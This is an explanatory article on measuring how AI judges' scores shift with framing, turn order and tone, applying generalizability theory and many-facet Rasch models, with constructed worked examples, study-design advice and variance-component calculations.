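# Measuring framing sensitivity in AI judges with generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch models

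## How educational measurement separates a score from the conditions that produced it

An AI judge is a language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of other systems or of people. Developers use AI judges where no answer key exists, for instance to grade an essay or pick the more helpful of two chatbot replies. The verdict should depend on the text being judged, but it can also depend on the surrounding conversation, such as a sentence naming the text's author. Framing sensitivity is a judge's tendency to score the same text differently when only those surroundings change.

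Examination boards faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, because marks for essays and oral examinations depend on who gives them. Educational measurement, the field that studies tests and marking, developed two methods to deal with it. Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each condition of measurement. Many-facet Rasch models estimate how far each condition raises or lowers scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, applies generalizability theory to AI judges unchanged, because it treats a judge as one more rater with its own leniency.

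### One essay, two examiners

Suppose one examiner gives an essay 7 out of 10 and another gives it 5. The second examiner may mark everything low, or may mark most essays as the first does but dislike this one, perhaps because it is informal. The gap may also be chance, and would disappear if both marked the essay again next week. Telling these explanations apart takes more than one essay. If both examiners mark many essays, we can do it at least partly, because a low marker will give lower marks throughout, while a distaste for informality will lower only the marks of informal essays.

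Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters to work of the same quality, and leniency is the opposite. Training does not reliably remove these differences. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) analysed a test of German for foreign university applicants, in which 29 trained and licensed raters marked the writing of 1,359 people. The raters' severities ranged over 4.26 logits, about a third of the range in the examinees' proficiency. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of one score category over the next lower one, so an examinee's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks were about 70 times greater with the most lenient rater than with the most severe.

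Differences in judge severity can decide who passes. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, studied a certification examination for laboratory technicians in which three of 15 thoroughly trained judges rated each of 287 examinees. One examinee scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33. After adjusting for the severity of their judges, the model gave the two nearly the same ability, 0.43 and 0.41 logits. A pass mark of 30 on raw scores would have failed the first and passed the second.

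Rater effects are not always large, though. Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, gives figures from the first cycle of PISA, the international survey of school students, in which four raters in each country marked reading answers under meticulous rules. In all five countries listed, differences in the raters' overall leniency, and in their leniency towards particular students or particular questions, each accounted for 0.25% of the score variance or less. Verhelst points out that the raters may still have disagreed unsystematically.

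### From examiners to framings

The same approach works if one AI judge replaces the two examiners and scores one reply twice, with a different sentence before the reply each time. Because the judge, the reply and the rubric stay the same, any difference between the scores comes from the added sentence or from chance. The framing is now analyzed the way the examiner was. It can lower scores overall, as a severe examiner does, and it can lower the scores of some replies more than others.

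A facet is a condition of measurement, such as judge, framing or tone, that can take several values and may affect the score. The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish, in this case the replies. Brennan (2025), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, first published in 1992, notes that objects of measurement are not usually called facets. Writers on Rasch models use the term more broadly, and the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes, counts examinees as a facet too. The narrower sense is more useful for AI judges because it separates the replies from the conditions that may affect their scores.

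Three facets belong to the conversation around a scored text. The examples here are invented.

- **Conversational framing** is what surrounds the scored text and bears on how a judge sees it, such as its stated author, the stated stakes or an asserted verdict, with text and rubric unchanged. Example: "A tax lawyer wrote this answer" in one run, "A first-year student wrote this answer" in the next.
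- **Turn order** covers the order of competing replies, the place of a passage within a dialogue, and the items judged earlier in the same context. Example: the same middling summary comes after three excellent ones in one session and after three poor ones in another.
- **Tone** is how politely, bluntly or emotionally something is worded, with its content unchanged. Example: "That figure is wrong" against "Sorry, but that figure is wrong."

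Tone is harder to treat as a separate condition, because an apology inside the scored reply changes the text being judged. Whether a different score then counts as an error depends on the rubric. A customer service rubric may be designed to reward politeness, but an arithmetic rubric should not reward it.

### Shifts and reorderings

The following scores are made up. One AI judge scores four replies to a medical question, out of 10, first with no framing and then under two framings.

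| Reply | No framing | "A student wrote this reply" | "A patient will act on this reply" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The student framing lowers every reply's score by one point. This is a main effect, a difference in average score between the values of a facet. The ranking stays A, B, C, D, so a developer who only wants the best reply will still choose the same one. But a developer with a pass mark of 5 will get a different result for C, which passes without the framing and fails with it. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same distinction for a judge that habitually uses the high end of a scale, which distorts the level of the scores but doesn't change the ranking of the systems.

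The patient framing leaves the average score at 6 but changes the order of the replies to B, D, A, C, so comparing averages alone would miss its effect. (B and D might be the cautious replies.) This is an interaction, an effect that differs between replies or judges and so can change their ranking. It is measured by subtracting the score the averages predict from the actual score. Reply A averages 6.5 across the unframed and patient columns, and since both columns have the same mean, its predicted score is 6.5 in each. It actually gets 8 unframed and 5 with the patient framing, so the interaction is +1.5 points in the first case and −1.5 in the second.

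Verhelst explains that when each reply is scored only once under each framing, an interaction between reply and framing can't be distinguished from random error. Separating them requires scoring the same reply under the same framing more than once. Interactions can also involve the judge. One AI judge might give lower scores to anything with a student's name on it while another's scores don't change with the label, so no single correction for the student framing would suit both.

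Many evaluations ask the judge to choose between two replies instead of scoring each. Severity that affects both scores equally doesn't change the choice, so A beats B with or without the student framing. An interaction between framing and reply can still change it, as when B beats A under the patient framing. Severity also matters if the two replies are shown under different framings, since A with the student label scores 7, the same as B without a label. All this assumes that the judge's choice matches the scores it would have given separately, which may not be true.

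When a judge chooses between two replies, their order can also affect the choice. This is called position bias, and it often favours the reply shown first. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the bias can leave overall accuracy unchanged on a balanced benchmark, since favouring the first reply helps as often as it hurts. Swapping the two replies reveals the bias, because a biased judge then picks a different reply.

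### Which replies meet which conditions

The table above has a crossed design, in which every reply gets a score under every framing. In a nested design, each value of one facet, such as a framing, has its own set of something else, such as replies. Suppose an evaluation presents all of system X's replies as a professional's work and all of system Y's as a student's. The replies are then nested within framings, and if X scores higher, nobody can tell whether its replies were better or the professional framing raised their scores. Linacre and colleagues describe the same problem with human judges. If one judge marks everybody's first answer and another marks everybody's second, a low average on the second may be due to a hard question or a severe judge.

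Nesting is useful mainly for saving effort. But Brennan advises a crossed design for the initial study, because researchers can use its results to work out how various nested designs would perform, and they can't use nested results to work out how a crossed design would perform.

The most extreme case is a facet with only one value in the data. The data then cannot show how much variance the facet adds, and the resulting reliability estimates are biased. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), calls this "the problem of one". A benchmark that wraps every reply in the same prompt has this problem with framing.

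Crossing framings with replies also requires showing the identical text under every framing, so a developer should store each reply. If each framing had a newly generated reply, the effect of the framing would mix with differences between the texts. Verhelst's example of young musicians playing for a jury illustrates the problem. A slip lowers every juror's mark if the whole jury hears one performance, but the slips differ if each candidate plays again for each juror.

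The investigator also decides how far the results should generalize by treating each facet as fixed or random. A facet is fixed when its values are the only ones of interest, and random when they stand for a larger set. The order of a pair is naturally fixed because there are only two positions. Stated authors are usually random because the lawyer and the student stand for any number of people a user might mention. A reply's universe score is its expected score over all the conditions that the investigator accepts as interchangeable, and the theory has no rule for which conditions to accept. In Brennan's running example, an imaginary researcher accepts college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, but another researcher might just as legitimately want high-school teachers.

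Reliability can change considerably depending on whether the conditions of measurement are treated as fixed or as a sample of many possible conditions. In Brennan's example, with three essay prompts and two raters, reliability is 0.74 if the prompts stand for many others and 0.88 if only those three matter. The higher figure applies only to those three prompts. Similarly, a reliability figure from a study that held the framing fixed gives no information about how the judge behaves under another framing. Not every condition can be fixed, because every repetition would then be the same measurement under the same conditions, and the error would be zero by definition.

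### Where the two methods come from

Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory separates that error by source, using analysis of variance to split the total variance of the scores into components, one for each facet and each interaction. The theory appeared in a series of articles in the 1960s and then in a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan describes that book as the first comprehensive treatment and as generally too difficult for beginners. Brennan's own 2001 book, *Generalizability Theory*, is more accessible.

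The other line of work starts with Georg Rasch, whose 1960 model makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Linacre's dissertation, *Many-faceted Rasch measurement* (1989), added further facets, such as rater severity. The many-facet Rasch model places the quality of the work and the severity of every facet on one log-odds scale and subtracts the severities from the quality.

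Language testers have long used generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch models together. Sawaki (2007), in *Construct validation of analytic rating scales in a speaking assessment*, describes generalizability theory as serving the design of the test as a whole, for example how many tasks and ratings it needed to be dependable enough, and Rasch analysis as a "magnifying glass" for individual candidates, raters and tasks. With AI judges, a developer can use generalizability theory to check whether framing adds enough variance to justify averaging over several framings. The developer can then use a Rasch model to identify which framing is severe, estimate by how much, and correct for it.

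If a framing is equally severe on every reply, a model can estimate that severity and remove it from the scores. An interaction between framing and reply is harder to correct, because an adjustment that raises reply A's score under the patient framing would make reply D's score less accurate.

### Why correlation with human scores misses severity

A common way to check an AI judge is to correlate its scores with human scores for the same replies. The following example uses three replies, again with constructed scores.

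| Reply | Human | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| E | 8 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 4 |
| G | 4 | 2 |

The human's and the judge's scores have a correlation of 1, although the judge scores every reply 2 points lower. Correlation uses only each score's distance from that rater's average. The human's average is 6 and the judge's is 4, but the distances are +2, 0 and −2 for both. Subtracting a constant from all of a rater's scores lowers their average by the same amount, so the distances don't change. With a pass mark of 5, however, the human passes two replies and the judge passes only one.

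Suppose the judge gave 8, 6 and 4 without framing, and the column of lower scores comes from a severe framing. The correlation is 1 in both cases, so it would not alert a developer who validated the judge in one setting and used it in the other to the drop in scores. If the severe framing applied to only some of the replies, the correlation would usually change, but the developer could not tell why from the correlation alone.

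Real raters come close to this pattern. In the Council of Europe chapter, two trained raters' marks for 20 essays correlated at 0.77, but the raters gave the same level on a four-level scale in only 20% of cases. Another pair's marks for 21 essays correlated at 0.66, and one rater never gave a lower level than the other. Counting exact agreements reveals that something is wrong, but it does not distinguish a constant shift from random scatter, and two equally severe raters will agree very well.

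Repeating a measurement under the same conditions does not show how those conditions affect the score. Verhelst gives the example of a student who always takes tests in a noisy school. The noise lowers every result by a similar amount, so retesting in the same school reproduces the loss and the student looks weaker. To measure the effect of the noise, one has to test equivalent groups in quiet and in noise and compare their averages. This experiment is easier with an AI judge, because it can score the same reply under different framings.

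## Designing a study in which framing, turn order and tone vary

To measure framing sensitivity, a developer deliberately varies the conditions under which the judge scores the same replies. The study's design limits which questions the scores can be used to answer, so the developer makes most of the decisions before the first call to the judge.

A developer has 200 stored replies to users' questions and one AI judge, which scores each reply from 1 to 5. Next to the reply it scores, the judge sees a comparison reply to the same question. The comparison reply never changes and gets no score. It only gives the scored reply a position, first or second. Three facets vary:

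| Facet | Values | Wording in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | no source, a person, an AI, an expert | "Here is a reply to the question", "Here is a person's reply to the question", and so on |
| Turn order | scored reply first, scored reply second | none |
| Tone | blunt, neutral, polite | "Score the reply", "The task is to score the reply", "Could you please score the reply? Thank you" |

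The judge scores every reply under all 24 combinations (4 framings × 2 orders × 3 tones) in each of two separate runs. That makes 48 calls per reply and 9,600 in total.

### Fixing the replies and the rubric

Everything that is not a facet, including the reply and the rubric, stays the same in all 9,600 calls. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also requires prompt variants to share the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring mode. If the expert framing came with a request for a bare number and the person framing with a request for a reasoned verdict, the study could not separate the effect of framing from the effect of format.

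The replies should resemble those the judge will score in use, and they shouldn't be too easy to score. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had to write a harder set of test answers because judges from one model family had scored the first set almost perfectly, leaving no errors to study. The set also shouldn't be padded with terrible replies, because a wider range of quality raises reliability coefficients even if the judge is no better.

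### Listing the conditions the judge will meet

The values of each facet should come from the judge's intended use, ideally from logs. For tone, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified how users addressed an AI in 250,000 conversations and found 81.5% blunt (terse commands with no softening), 11.6% neutral, 5.6% polite, 0.9% rude and 0.4% deferential. The example's three tones (blunt, neutral and polite) cover 98.7% of those conversations, while a study that compared only rude with deferential requests would cover 1.3%.

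These figures describe people talking to an assistant, so they matter most for a judge that reads users' messages. When a developer writes the judge's only prompt, there is just one tone to consider. Even a rare framing belongs in the study if someone could gain by adding it.

The number of factors soon grows too large for a fully crossed design. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot of the factors that vary in deployment, followed by a larger study of those that matter. In Messing's applications, one or two factors, most often the choice of judge, accounted for most of the variance. The constructed example has only one judge, so its results apply only to that judge.

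### Which framings are admissible

A framing belongs in the study only if it leaves the criterion unchanged. One test is whether the added sentence would entitle a careful human scorer using the rubric to give a different score. If it would, the sentence has changed the criterion, and a judge that responds to it has made no error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that applies generalizability theory to simulated scores, calls a paraphrase that adds a criterion "a different instrument, not a different prompt". A framing that relaxes a criterion is also a different instrument.

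The "lenient" persona in *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), a study of small language models as judges, fails this test. The models had to decide whether a student's answer was correct. The basic prompt tells the judge to compare the final answer with the known right answer and ignore the reasoning. The lenient persona, which comes before that prompt, describes a supportive teacher and adds "Give partial credit for partially correct reasoning". With this persona, the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 86.79% to 76.59% over 64,824 judgments, while that of Qwen3-14B fell by only 0.11 points.

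A judge that accepts a half-right answer under this persona is following its instructions. This casts doubt on the reading by Laddha and colleagues, who call the personas adversarial and treat the first result as a weakness and the second as robustness. Qwen3-14B may apply a firm standard of correctness, or it may have given the basic prompt more weight than the persona, and its accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. A study of framing sensitivity would count the 10.2-point drop as a framing effect, although much of it may come from the persona changing the rubric.

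The other five personas have the same problem. Under the "logic" persona, for instance, factual correctness matters only where it affects logical validity. An admissible version of the lenient persona would drop every sentence about credit and errors. Even the word "supportive" implies some generosity, so "You are a teacher" would be safer.

Whether a framing is admissible also depends on the rubric. "A first-year student wrote this answer" is irrelevant to a rubric for factual accuracy but relevant to one that scores work against what its author should know. Expert authorship is a harder case because it is some evidence that a reply is right, and a judge that can't check a claim might reasonably give it weight. The developer has to decide beforehand whether the rubric allows this. The constructed example assumes that it doesn't, as in exams where examiners don't see candidates' names.

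In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) vary a judge's prompt only through typos, line breaks and synonyms. They argue that a fully reworded sentence or a changed evaluation framing makes "a new measurement instrument", which needs its own reliability check, on the grounds that such changes substantially alter a model's output. This restriction suits a developer who writes one prompt and keeps it, but developers can't control the framings that arrive with users' conversations. Excluding a condition because it moves the scores would also remove the effect under study. The developer should therefore decide which conditions to admit based on what the words mean, before seeing any scores.

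A single inadmissible variant can dominate the results. Messing analysed a multiple-choice test under several prompt variants, one of which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to that variant were truncated. Messing excluded it, and prompt-related effects then made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Including the variant and marking the truncated responses wrong would have raised that share to 70%.

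### Checking that wordings are equivalent

A program can do some of the checks. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) present a benchmark of 880 items that tests whether judges give the same verdict when only the wording of the instruction changes. They withdrew an earlier version, partly because one of its instructions reversed the question, which made every judge look less consistent than it was. In the new version, a program checks that the two instructions in each pair allow the same answers, keep the question in the same direction, use the vocabulary of the same task and are not near-duplicates.

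Bellibatlu and colleagues concede that passing these checks doesn't prove that two instructions call for the same judgement, so people need to read and compare them. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had three annotators rate how far pairs of judge prompts required the same evaluation task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, but the AI judges' scores still changed with the wording. Agreement between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Across wordings, it averaged between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the task. Part of that drop may reflect real differences in meaning, since the annotators' average rating was some way below 100.

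Kishore recommends that two experts confirm that all wordings are equivalent before data collection, but also warns that nearly identical paraphrases will make a judge look more stable than it is.

Requests in different tones need the same check. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the rude requests also told the judge not to bother with explanations, which changes the task as well as the tone.

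### A control without a source

Compared with a prompt with no framing, "Here is an expert's reply to the question" adds a sentence and names a source, so either could explain a rise in scores. The no-source framing, "Here is a reply to the question", keeps the sentence but leaves out the source, so comparing the two isolates the effect of naming an expert. If replies score just as high under the person framing, which replaces "an expert" with "a person", expertise isn't what affects the scores.

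The control matters even more when a framing asserts a verdict, such as "An expert says that this reply is wrong". The right control is then "This reply is wrong", which keeps the assertion but removes the speaker, because an assertion can sway a model by itself. Hu and Qu found in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) that most of what looks like deference to a group persists without any speaker.

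### Several wordings for each tone

The constructed example has one polite request, "Could you please score the reply? Thank you". If this wording raises scores, the cause might be its politeness, its question form or its extra length. To find out whether politeness is the cause, the developer needs several polite, several neutral and several blunt requests. Each wording belongs to only one tone, so wordings are nested within tones.

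Three wordings per tone would triple the study to 28,800 calls. The extra calls let the developer compare differences between tones with differences between wordings of the same tone. If the three polite requests differ among themselves as much as polite requests differ from blunt ones, there is no evidence of a tone effect. For one judge in Zhang and Li's experiment, for example, one odd paraphrase out of three produced the whole apparent effect of deferential requests.

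Framings need several wordings for the same reason, since "an expert" could also be "a specialist" or "a professor of medicine". With three wordings for each framing and each tone, the study would grow to 86,400 calls. If the developer instead draws one of the three wordings at random for each reply and tone, the study stays at 9,600 calls, and the developer can still estimate each wording's average effect on scores. But the developer can no longer separate the effect of politeness on an individual reply's score from the effect of the specific polite sentence used, because each reply is paired with only one such sentence.

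### What an incomplete design saves

The full design crosses replies, framings, orders and tones, so we can estimate 15 effects separately (4 main effects and 11 interactions), as well as the noise between runs. Smaller designs use fewer calls but can't separate some of these effects. The figures below are also invented.

| Design | Calls | What the developer can no longer separate |
|---|---|---|
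| Full design | 9,600 | nothing on this list |
| One run instead of two | 4,800 | a reply's reaction to one exact combination of framing, order and tone from chance |
| Each reply meets two framings in first position and the other two in second, drawn at random | 4,800 | a reply's reaction to a framing from its reaction to that framing in that position |
| Each framing always comes in the same tone | 3,200 | framing from tone |
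| Neutral tone and first position only | 1,600 | anything to do with order or tone, because neither varies |

The third and fourth designs both skip combinations, but the fourth can lose more information. The third randomly assigns framings to positions for each reply. Over 200 replies, every framing occurs in both positions, so the average effects of framing and order can still be separated. In the fourth, the expert framing might always appear with the polite request, making it impossible to tell which of the two raised the scores, however many replies are judged. A developer who can use only one tone per framing can avoid this problem by drawing the tone at random for each reply, which takes the same 3,200 calls.

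JudgeSense also has an incomplete design. Each item appears with only two of the five wordings for its task, so different wordings are tested on different items. Bellibatlu and colleagues can report how often a verdict changes when the wording does, but they don't claim that one wording is more stable than another.

The full design isn't always worth the cost. For a safety benchmark of 141 items, Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges, without repeated calls, would reduce the standard error of the average score by 49% at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. Five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the baseline cost. These projections are for a benchmark's average score, however. A developer who wants to know which replies score higher under a particular framing has more reason to use the full design,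 because they need to estimate how framing interacts with replies.

### Randomising and repeating the calls

Each call should start with a fresh context, because otherwise the items judged earlier become an unrecorded condition. The developer should also run all 9,600 calls in random order. If all the expert calls ran on Monday and all the no-source calls on Tuesday, a model update on Monday night would look like a framing effect.

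The second run is needed to measure how much a judge's ratings vary under identical conditions. For example, two of the judges in JudgeSense rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5 under two wordings of the instruction, and each also received the same wording twice.

| Judge | Same rating under two wordings | Same rating when the wording is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.8% | 100% |
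| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.8% | 63.0% |

Llama never contradicted itself on an unchanged prompt, so all of its disagreement in the first column comes from the wording. DeepSeek has a similar rate in that column, but it disagreed with itself about as often when the prompt stayed the same. This doesn't make DeepSeek robust. Bellibatlu and colleagues decline to interpret results where a judge gives the same verdict on an unchanged prompt less than 90% of the time, because a change in wording can't lower that judge's agreement much further.

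How much a judge varies between runs depends on its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Subasic and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.89 between repeated runs at a temperature close to zero, but only 0.39 at 0.7. The study should use the temperature at which the judge will be used. The two runs may also give identical results, as they did in a pilot by Zhu with 20 responses. The second run then adds nothing, and the calls are better used to test more wordings.

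### Logging versions, settings and unparsed outputs

For every call, the developer should record the exact model version, the date, the settings and the raw output. Providers update models without notice, as Kishore points out, so a model name without a version doesn't identify a judge. Settings can matter just as much. In a pilot for JudgeSense, a misconfigured setting made a judge so inconsistent with itself that the wording effect disappeared, and the mistake couldn't be detected from the output.

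Some outputs will contain no usable score, which is harmless only if these gaps are scattered. Kishore deleted 3% of the simulated ratings at random, and no variance estimate changed by more than 0.001. Real gaps tend to cluster. Zhu's judge returned 30 unusable outputs out of 210, all on three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions lost every response. The judge got 4.72% of its individual verdicts wrong if the unusable outputs are excluded, and 18.3% if they are all counted as errors. Zhu's published data omit the raw text of these outputs, so it is unclear whether the judge refused, ran out of space or broke the format.

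Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals separately from malformed outputs because the two need different remedies. In a framing study, the developer should also count each of them under every framing. If the judge refuses more often when the stated author is an expert, the average score under that framing comes from a different set of replies than the averages under the other framings.

### How many values each facet needs

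Zhu tested by simulation how well a study can measure the effect of phrasing when it crosses 210 responses with three phrasings of the scoring instruction. Each of four scenarios had 200 simulated studies. On average the studies recovered the phrasing variance closely. Where the true value was 0.362 they gave 0.365, and where it was 0.175 they gave 0.177. (The variance between responses was about 1.)

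The value of 0.175 is for a deterministic judge, which always gives a response the same score under the same phrasing. Repeated calls to such a judge would show perfect reliability, however much the phrasing affected its scores. Zhu's design detects this effect and expresses it through the dependability coefficient, Φ, which measures reliability when the score level itself matters. Here Φ is the variance between responses divided by the sum of that variance and all the error variance. It averaged 0.865, but the 5th and 95th percentiles for single studies were 0.667 and 0.988. Depending on which three phrasings they used, developers testing the same judge could conclude that phrasing hardly matters or that a third of the variance in scores is error.

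Having 210 responses doesn't prevent this. They allow a very precise estimate of the average score under each phrasing, but the phrasing variance has to be estimated from only three such averages. If phrasing effects are normally distributed and *k* is the number of phrasings, the standard deviation of the variance estimate is roughly the true variance times √(2/(*k* − 1)). For three phrasings that factor is 1, so the typical error is as large as the variance. Zhu's simulated estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183 around the true value of 0.175. The factor falls to 0.63 with six phrasings and 0.47 with ten, which fits Kishore's advice to use six to ten paraphrases.

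When a facet has few values, its interaction with responses can be estimated much more precisely than its main effect. In Kishore's simulated data, with 120 responses and three models, the estimated variance between the models' average scores was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The estimated variance for the interaction between responses and models was 0.154, with a much narrower interval from 0.126 to 0.191, because all 120 responses contribute to the estimate.

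In the constructed example, turn order is a fixed facet, so its two values are enough. The four framings are also enough if the developer treats framing as fixed, because each framing's average then rests on 2,400 calls, but they are too few if framing is a random facet. Wordings are nearly always a sample from a larger set, so adding wordings is the best use of extra calls. The developer can free up calls by using fewer replies and runs. With 100 replies, three wordings per tone and one run, the study takes 7,200 calls. A second run for 20 of the replies, to measure the noise, brings the total to 8,640. This design has nine wordings instead of the original three and still takes fewer calls than the original 9,600.

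## Estimating how much variance each facet adds

The 9,600 scores from the full design differ partly because some replies are better than others, some framings attract higher scores, and the judge doesn't always give the same score to the same reply under the same framing. A G-study (G for generalizability) estimates the variance from each source. A D-study (D for decision) uses these estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, including ones that haven't been run.

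### A score as a sum of effects

The theory writes each score as the average of all scores plus a series of effects:

score = grand mean + reply + framing + order + tone + reply by framing + reply by order + reply by tone + higher interactions + run-to-run error

Suppose all scores average 3.0 and the scores under one framing average 3.2, so that framing's effect is +0.2. A reply that averages 4.0 over all conditions should then average 4.2 under this framing. If it averages 3.9 instead, the interaction between reply and framing is −0.3. Run-to-run error is the change in score when the judge scores the same reply again under the same framing, order and tone.

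A higher-order interaction is a shift in a reply's score under a particular combination of conditions, such as the expert framing in second position only. The constructed example pools these interactions into one term. Interactions that don't involve the reply, such as framing by order, are zero in the example, but a developer working with real data would add terms for them.

Each effect has a variance component, the part of the score variance due to that effect. If the effects are independent, the components add up to the variance of a single score.

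### From mean squares to variance components

The older way to estimate the components is analysis of variance. For each effect it produces a mean square, a measure of how much the relevant averages differ. These are the constructed results for 200 replies, four framings, two orders, three tones and two runs:

| Source | Mean square | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 31.32 | 0.60 | 64% |
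| Framing | 121.24 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Order | 49.12 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Tone | 64.48 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Reply by framing | 1.24 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Reply by order | 1.12 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Reply by tone | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Higher interactions, pooled | 0.16 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Runs | 0.06 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Total | | 0.94 | |

A mean square can't be read as a variance component, because it depends on how many scores go into each average and also contains variance from other sources. Brennan lists what each mean square should contain in a design with two facets, and the same pattern extends to three. We can solve the equations from the bottom of the table upwards:

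- **Runs:** the mean square contains only run-to-run error, so the component is 0.06.
- **Higher interactions:** the mean square contains the run error plus twice the component, because there are two runs. (0.16 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.05.
- **Reply by framing:** each reply has 12 scores under each framing (2 orders × 3 tones × 2 runs). (1.24 − 0.16) / 12 = 0.09.
- **Framing:** each framing has 2,400 scores. Its average also depends on how these particular 200 replies react to it, so the mean square for reply by framing comes off first. (121.24 − 1.24) / 2,400 = 0.05.
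- **Reply:** each reply has 48 scores. Subtracting the three interaction mean squares removes the 0.16 three times instead of once, so the formula adds it back twice. (31.32 − 1.24 − 1.12 − 0.48 + 0.32) / 48 = 0.60.

A facet's share of the total variance should include both its main effect and its interaction with replies, because both affect scores. Framing contributes 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14, which is 15% of the total variance of 0.94. Order contributes 0.05, or 5%, and tone 0.04, or 4%. Nearly two thirds of framing's contribution is interaction, so correcting each framing's average would leave most of that variance.

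The newer way is a mixed model, which estimates all the components together. In R, a statistics language, the function lmer from the package lme4 accepts this formula:

```
score ~ 1 + (1|reply) + (1|framing) + (1|order) + (1|tone)
  + (1|reply:framing) + (1|reply:order) + (1|reply:tone)
  + (1|reply:framing:order:tone)
```

The first 1 is the grand mean. A term such as (1|framing) gives each framing its own shift from that mean and estimates the variance of those shifts. A colon marks an interaction, and the last term pools the higher-order interactions. Run-to-run error is the residual, so it needs no term of its own.

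By default, lmer uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which searches for the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, after allowing for the estimated mean. When every combination has the same number of scores, both methods normally give the same estimates, and Kishore found them identical to three decimals. REML also works when some scores are missing, so it suits a judge that sometimes returns unusable output.

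In either method, how to model runs depends on what a run is. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to an R package for such studies, simulates a run effect that shifts all cases in a run together. That makes sense if a run is a day or a model version. If the runs are independent calls, the first run of one reply has no connection with the first run of another, so run variation belongs in the remaining error, where Kishore puts it.

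### Error in rankings and error in levels

How much of the variance counts as error depends on what the scores are for. A developer who only ranks replies can ignore anything that moves all of them equally. Relative error variance, written σ²(δ), therefore includes only components that involve the reply and a condition, plus the run error. For one call:

σ²(δ) = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.26

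A developer who uses the score itself, for instance with a pass mark, also has to count the main effects of framing, order and tone. Absolute error variance, σ²(Δ), adds them:

σ²(Δ) = 0.26 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.34

Two coefficients compare these errors with the variance between replies, which is the signal. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², uses relative error, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, uses absolute error:

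Eρ² = σ²(reply) / (σ²(reply) + σ²(δ)) = 0.60 / 0.86 = 0.70

Φ = σ²(reply) / (σ²(reply) + σ²(Δ)) = 0.60 / 0.94 = 0.64

By contrast, if the judge scores all 200 replies twice under one framing, order and tone, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.93. The framing's effect on a given reply's score is the same in both runs, so it looks like a stable property of the reply. The interactions therefore count as signal, which rises to 0.60 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.80. Only the run error of 0.06 counts as noise, so the correlation is 0.80 / 0.86 = 0.93.

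Brennan (2021), in *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory*, advises reporting error variances alongside almost any coefficient. The square root of the absolute error variance is the standard error of a score, here √0.34 = 0.58 points on the five-point scale. A developer can compare this error with the score differences that matter in use. The coefficients don't allow that comparison, because they also depend on how much the replies differ. If the developer had chosen more similar replies, with a variance of 0.30 instead of 0.60, the same judge with the same errors would have an Eρ² of 0.54.

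Zhu showed the same problem with KR-20, which equals Eρ² when a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts on a list of criteria and the criteria are the only facet. Zhu's judge had an error rate of 4.72% and a KR-20 of 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no judging error. In simulations at the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how widely the answers varied in quality. So a coefficient of 0.52 in this setting isn't evidence of a poor judge.

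### What averaging removes

A developer can reduce error by scoring each reply under several conditions and averaging the scores. If two framings have independent effects, each with variance σ², the sum of those effects has variance 2σ². The average is half the sum, so its variance is one quarter of 2σ², or σ²/2. The average of F such effects has variance σ²/F.

Brennan's rule extends this to every component: divide it by the number of values of each facet in its name. With F framings, O orders, T tones and R runs of each combination:

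σ²(δ) = σ²(reply by framing)/F + σ²(reply by order)/O + σ²(reply by tone)/T + σ²(higher)/(F×O×T) + σ²(runs)/(F×O×T×R)

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(framing)/F + σ²(order)/O + σ²(tone)/T

The variance between replies stays at 0.60, because averaging over conditions doesn't make the replies more alike. Extra runs reduce only the last term of σ²(δ). Five runs under one condition give

σ²(δ) = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.06/5 = 0.212

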